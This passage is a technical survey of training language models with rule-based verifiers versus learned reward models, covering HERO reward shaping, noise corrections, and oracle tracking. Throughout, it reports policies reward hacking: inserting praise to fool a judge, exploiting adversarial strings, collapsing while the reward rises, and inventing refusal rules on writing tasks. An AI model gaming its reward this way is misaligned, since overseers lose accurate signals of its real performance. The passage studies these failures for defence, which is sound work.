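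HERO uses the rule to sort a question's answers into accepted and rejected, and the reward model to rank the answers within each set. Let s be an answer's reward-model score, and let s_min and s_max be the lowest and highest scores in its set. The rewards are

rejected answers: −α + 2α(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

accepted answers: 1 − β + 2β(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

For easily checked problems, α and β are both 0.05, so rejected answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. An answer alone in its set gets the bottom of that set's range, because the full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

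The table applies the method to four answers with invented reward-model scores. The rule accepts only answer A.

| Answer | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage, rule only | Advantage, HERO | Advantage, reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepted) | 5 | 0.95 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +0.35 |
| B (rejected) | 7 | 0.05 | −0.58 | −0.45 | +1.27 |
| C (rejected) | 4 | 0.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.12 |
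| D (rejected) | 1 | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.70 | −1.50 |

HERO prevents training from reinforcing B if B is wrong but persuasive. If B is right but in an unusual format, HERO only slightly reduces its penalty.

The protection disappears when the rule rejects every answer. If it had rejected A as well, the four rewards would lie within 0.1 of one another, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages would be exactly those in the last column. On hard questions, where most groups contain no right answer, the reward model therefore determines the whole update, however small α is. This lets the policy learn where the rule provides no signal, but it also lets the policy exploit the reward model. The risk may be manageable. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a process reward model only when every answer fails, and it avoided the reward hacking that occurred when such a model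 supplied the whole reward.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. They gave GPT-4o the reference answers and had it grade the tests that are hard to check by rule.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
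| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO also had the best averages with a second base model, OctoThinker-8B. A plain weighted sum of the rule's output and the reward model's score helped little. The best of three weightings scored 58.7 on the easily checked tests, about the same as the rule alone. A reward model ten times as large brought no clear benefit either, so how the two signals are combined seems to matter more than the reward model's size.

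The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives the rule-based check much less influence. Its policy learns to simulate software environments, for example by predicting what a terminal will print after a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average times five is the main reward. For some tasks, a program also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The team mixes the judge's reward and the program's result at 9 to 1. If that means a weighted average for each prediction, passing the check adds 2.5 points, which is less than the gain from a 0.6 lead in the judge's average score. A prediction that fails the check can then outrank one that passes, which HERO never allows.

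The policy learned to exploit this judge by inserting praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team relied on the program's verdicts, told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content, and showed it only the prediction. The team also tried asking a judge whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. That reward barely worked, because the verdict becomes arbitrary once the prediction is nearly identical to the real output.

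### Correcting for known error rates

Random errors mainly slow learning, but more computing may not make up for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the grading of grade-school mathematics problems and increased computing by sampling more answers per question. Even with much more computing, the trained models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, remained less accurate than models trained with error-free grading.

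A developer who knows the error rates can instead adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Since wrong answers earn FPR on average and right ones earn FPR + J, subtracting FPR and dividing by J turns these averages into 0 and 1:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

This is called the backward correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated an FPR of 21.6% and an FNR of 32.4% for one reward model, so its J is 0.46. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.70 and a rejected one gets −0.47. The average reward is 0.676 × 1.70 − 0.324 × 0.47 = 1 for a right answer and 0.216 × 1.70 − 0.784 × 0.47 = 0 for a wrong one.

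GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. They start with the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the grader's errors add:

[p × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

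Here p is the average corrected reward, which estimates the pass rate. They also applied the correction to Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on grade-school problems by 2.3 points with each of two real reward models, and Llama-3.2-1B's by 4.5 and 6.7 points. In programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

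The correction multiplies all the advantages for a question by the same positive number, so it changes the size of the update but not which answers training favors. It can't identify which answers the grader misjudged. In Dr. GRPO, with one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, that number is always 1/J. A developer could get the same updates by dividing the learning rate by J and multiplying the penalty for moving away from the reference policy by J, so ordinary tuning may produce some of the reported gain.

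The study also shows signs of large random variation between runs. When the researchers corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's usual division, accuracy with one reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They took this as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary. By their derivation, however, the two runs have the same advantages and should differ only by chance. The 3.7-point drop is larger than the full correction's gain of 2.7 points in the same comparison.

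A second method, the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, needs only the false negative rate. The following weights achieve this:

accepted answers: FNR

rejected answers: −(1 − FNR)

A right answer then averages (1 − FNR) × FNR − FNR × (1 − FNR) = 0, and a wrong one averages FPR × FNR − (1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) = −J. On average, training leaves right answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely, as long as J is positive. Unlike the backward correction, this one doesn't divide by J, so it doesn't amplify noise when J is small. Group normalization would cancel this correction too, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after normalizing. They estimate the FNR during training by sending about a tenth of the rule's rejections to a small verifier. With planted errors that depended on the answer's format, the policy scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4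 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over an uncorrected rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Relying on rejections also suits graders whose rejections are more reliable than their acceptances. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found this pattern in public tests for code, constraint checks for logic puzzles, and a language model that checked answers to olympiad problems. A policy can learn more from rejections when the grader catches more of the wrong answers. The code tests rejected 82% to 91% of wrong answers, but the language model rejected 9% to 13%.

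Both corrections assume that errors are random given whether the answer is right. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from the policy's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. J is negative on a question with such a label, and a correction based on the dataset's average J, which is positive, can't reverse the direction of the update. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither correction has been tested against false positives that a policy can exploit. If a policy did exploit them, a false positive rate measured before training would soon be out of date.

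The estimates can also be wrong from the start. El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions, and AceMath-7B-RM had a false positive rate of 2.0% on them. Tao and colleagues tested the same reward model on harder problems, where it accepted 18.1% of wrong answers even at the strictest threshold. A developer should therefore measure the rates on the policy's own answers, as in the audit before training.

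### Keeping the grader current

A policy's answers change during training, so a fixed grader increasingly has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that lost accuracy for this reason. DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses the problem by labeling new proofs from the improving prover and retraining the verifier on them.

A developer can also look for a judge's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched a judge's output probabilities for short strings that made it accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject answers containing them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The original judge caused eight collapses across two datasets, and the retrained judge prevented all of them. But a new search found other strings that made the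 retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

Another option is to replace the grader with a trusted check on some training steps. Suppose the check replaces the grader on a share f of steps. An exploit that always fools the grader then earns 1 − f on average, while genuine attempts earn their success rate q. The exploit spreads as long as

1 − f > q

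With a trusted check on every tenth step, exploits keep an advantage over genuine attempts until those attempts succeed more than 90% of the time. Checking every second step lowers that threshold to 50%. This fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where training with a trusted check every ten steps was delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing collapse took a check every two steps, and even then the policy kept using the trigger.

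Checks this frequent are realistic only if a program or another model does them. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, checking every second step covers 64,000 answers. Checking only every tenth step would still take an expert more than 2,000 hours at ten minutes per answer.

Checking only the answers the grader accepts takes less work, because a rejected answer can't be a false positive. With both error rates at 10% and a pass rate of 5%, the grader accepts 14% of answers, and rechecking those removes every false positive. The number of checks grows if the pass rate rises or an exploit spreads. Choosing what to check can also matter for policies that train on their own majority answers. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems, but not when they picked them at random.

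### Tracking an oracle beside the reward

A rising reward can mean that the policy is improving or that it has learned to exploit the reward model. To tell the difference, the developer regularly regrades a sample of answers with an oracle that is not used in training. The oracle can be an answer key, a group of experts or a stronger judge, although policies have fooled stronger judges too.

Tao and colleagues saw reward and accuracy diverge especially clearly when they used AceMath-7B-RM as the only reward on problems that are hard to check by rule. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy on MATH-500 was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, and near zero at step 150. When they trained on a mix of hard-to-check and easily checked problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 and fell to nearly zero within the next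 50 steps. On easily checked problems alone, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy settled at about 80%.

The gap between the average reward and the oracle's score can also change when nothing is wrong. With an FPR of 10% and a J of 0.8, the average reward is 26% at a pass rate of 20% and 58% at a pass rate of 60%, so it goes from above the true accuracy to below it as the policy improves. The false positive rate is easier to interpret because it stays steady when the reward model's errors are random and rises when the policy finds an exploit. It can also rise because the policy's ordinary mistakes have become harder to spot, but either way the reward has become less reliable. With 300 wrong answers per check, the margin of error around a rate of 10% is about 3.4 points, so a rise to 20% would be obvious.

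No study gives a universal stopping point, so a developer should set one before training. A reasonable rule is to stop when the oracle's score has been below its peak by more than the margin of error at two checks in a row, then return to the best saved version. Tao and colleagues' results suggest checking at least every 25 steps at first, because a policy can lose most of its ability within 50 steps. The best of many versions scores highest partly by luck, so its final score should come from questions that weren't used to choose it.

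Stopping before the policy collapses can also make a reward model look safer than it is. Tao and colleagues list a final MATH-500 score of 79.6% for the policy trained on hard problems with the reward model alone. That can't be the score after the collapse, so the comparison presumably uses an earlier version of the policy.

A developer should also test abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that noisy rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9. Average accuracy can also hide losses. In one set of runs that rewarded agreement with the majority answer, policies became unable to solve 21.6% of the problems they could solve before and learned only 0.7% new ones, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

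AI monitors can help detect reward hacking but still miss a lot of it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a language model that compared ten attempts at a time scored 0.63 on a detection measure where 1 is perfect, up from 0.45 when it saw each one separately. On hacks that involved the meaning of the code, it scored at most 0.4.

Essays have no answer key, but a developer can include questions with checkable answers in the regular tests. In Tao and colleagues' runs, testing on MATH-500 revealed the collapse even though the training problems came from elsewhere. Such questions might not reveal an exploit that works only on writing tasks, such as the model inventing a rule that forbids the request, so someone also has to read the essays.

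### Testing whether a reward model can replace a verifier

None of these safeguards shows that a reward model is as safe to train on as a verifier. A developer can test that directly with checkable tasks:

1. Choose tasks that a rule checks almost perfectly and that leave the starting policy much to learn. Exclude any whose answers were in the reward model's training data.
2. Train some policies on the verifier and others on the reward model, which never sees the key. Use the same questions and put equal effort into tuning.
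3. Train control policies on coin-flip rewards and on rewards for format alone.
4. Continue well after the verifier-trained policies stop improving, because some exploits take hundreds of steps to appear.
5. Use the verifier to grade every policy on new questions, and report the last version as well as the best.
6. Repeat with several random seeds and at least two model families.

Two studies have run part of this test. The table averages scores on each study's easily checked mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the reward model's gain as a share of the verifier's gain.

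| Study and policy | Before | Verifier | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where and What to Reward?*, Qwen3-4B | 38.4 | 45.8 | 44.5 | 82% |
| *Where and What to Reward?*, Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 95% |
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 58.3 | 56.4 | 81% |
| Tao and colleagues, OctoThinker-8B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 112% |

The reward models did nearly as well as the verifiers, and they improved both reasoning and formatting. In *Where and What to Reward?*, reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to 19.6% with the verifier and to 20.8% with the reward model.

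But these tests may have been too easy. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on chat requests, with the same reward model and without a set of mathematics problems, the policy still got 98% of the gain from training with the verifier. Much of the improvement may therefore come from ability the base model already had, as Shao and colleagues proposed for the Qwen models that improved with random rewards. The runs were also short, with 60 rounds of 1,024 answers each.

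Results from El Mansouri and colleagues are less favorable. Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7% on grade-school problems with error-free rewards, but only 52.5% with AceMath-7B-RM's uncorrected verdicts. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 74.3% and 70.9%. Testing only one model family could easily have missed the larger shortfall.

Equivalence also takes many runs to establish. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and a one-point difference between two runs could easily be chance. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval to stay within it. If scores typically vary by 1.5 points between runs, five runs per grader give a confidence interval of about 2.2 points either way on the difference between graders, and ten give 1.4. Rare collapses are harder to rule out. If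 a reward model causes collapse in one run out of five, there is still about a one-in-three chance that five runs will all succeed.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Passing this test would be most useful if it also showed that a reward model is safe to use on essays and research plans. *Where and What to Reward?* studied the related question of whether the policy's skills transfer between domains. They transferred well from chat to mathematics but less well from mathematics to chat.

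| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, judged by Qwen2-72B | AlpacaEval, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | – |
| Mathematics, rule-based verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| Questions from many fields, model-based verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 11.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 21.9 |

More checkable data is unlikely to close the gap. Another team trained a model with the same model-based verifier on 46 times as many questions, and it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. So a reward model seems necessary for the qualities such tests measure. But the size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge, and no human evaluators compared the answers.

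Skill transfer also doesn't show that the reward model is equally reliable in both domains. The collapse that Tao and colleagues recorded is more direct evidence, and it is discouraging. Even within mathematics, training with the same reward model was stable on easily checked problems but collapsed on hard-to-check ones. However, the researchers had selected the hard-to-check problems because sampled solutions failed the rule-based checker, so those problems were probably also more difficult, and the difficulty may have caused the collapse.

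A developer can make the test more informative by varying factors that might affect the result, such as the subject and difficulty of the problems. If a reward model trained without any logic or physics problems can replace the verifier on both, including on the hardest questions, it is more likely to work on unfamiliar tasks. Even this wouldn't test judgements of taste or importance, because checkable problems don't involve them.

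### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories have published more about how they combine rewards than about how often those rewards are wrong. The published systems mostly restrict learned preference rewards to tasks with no better grader. DeepSeek-R1's developers also used them only near the end of training. *Where and What to Reward?* gives some support for using them last. Training on the verifier first and the reward model second produced scores of 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. These were at least as high as the scores from either reward alone, though the combination used twice as much training.

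*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* reports that, in a preliminary experiment for Tencent's search agent, training on search alone raised the search reward but made the model worse at mathematics, science and logic. The developers therefore trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, logic and science. In the final stage, the search agent writes answers to general questions, and training moves its word probabilities toward those of the relevant expert, while search training continues. This recovers general skills without using a preference model to grade the answers.

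OpenAI may have gone further. Press reports in 2025 said it was using a "universal verifier", a language model that checks another model's answers by researching them in various sources. The reports are evidence that OpenAI was pursuing a general grader, but they left the technical details unclear and don't show that the grader was as reliable as a program.
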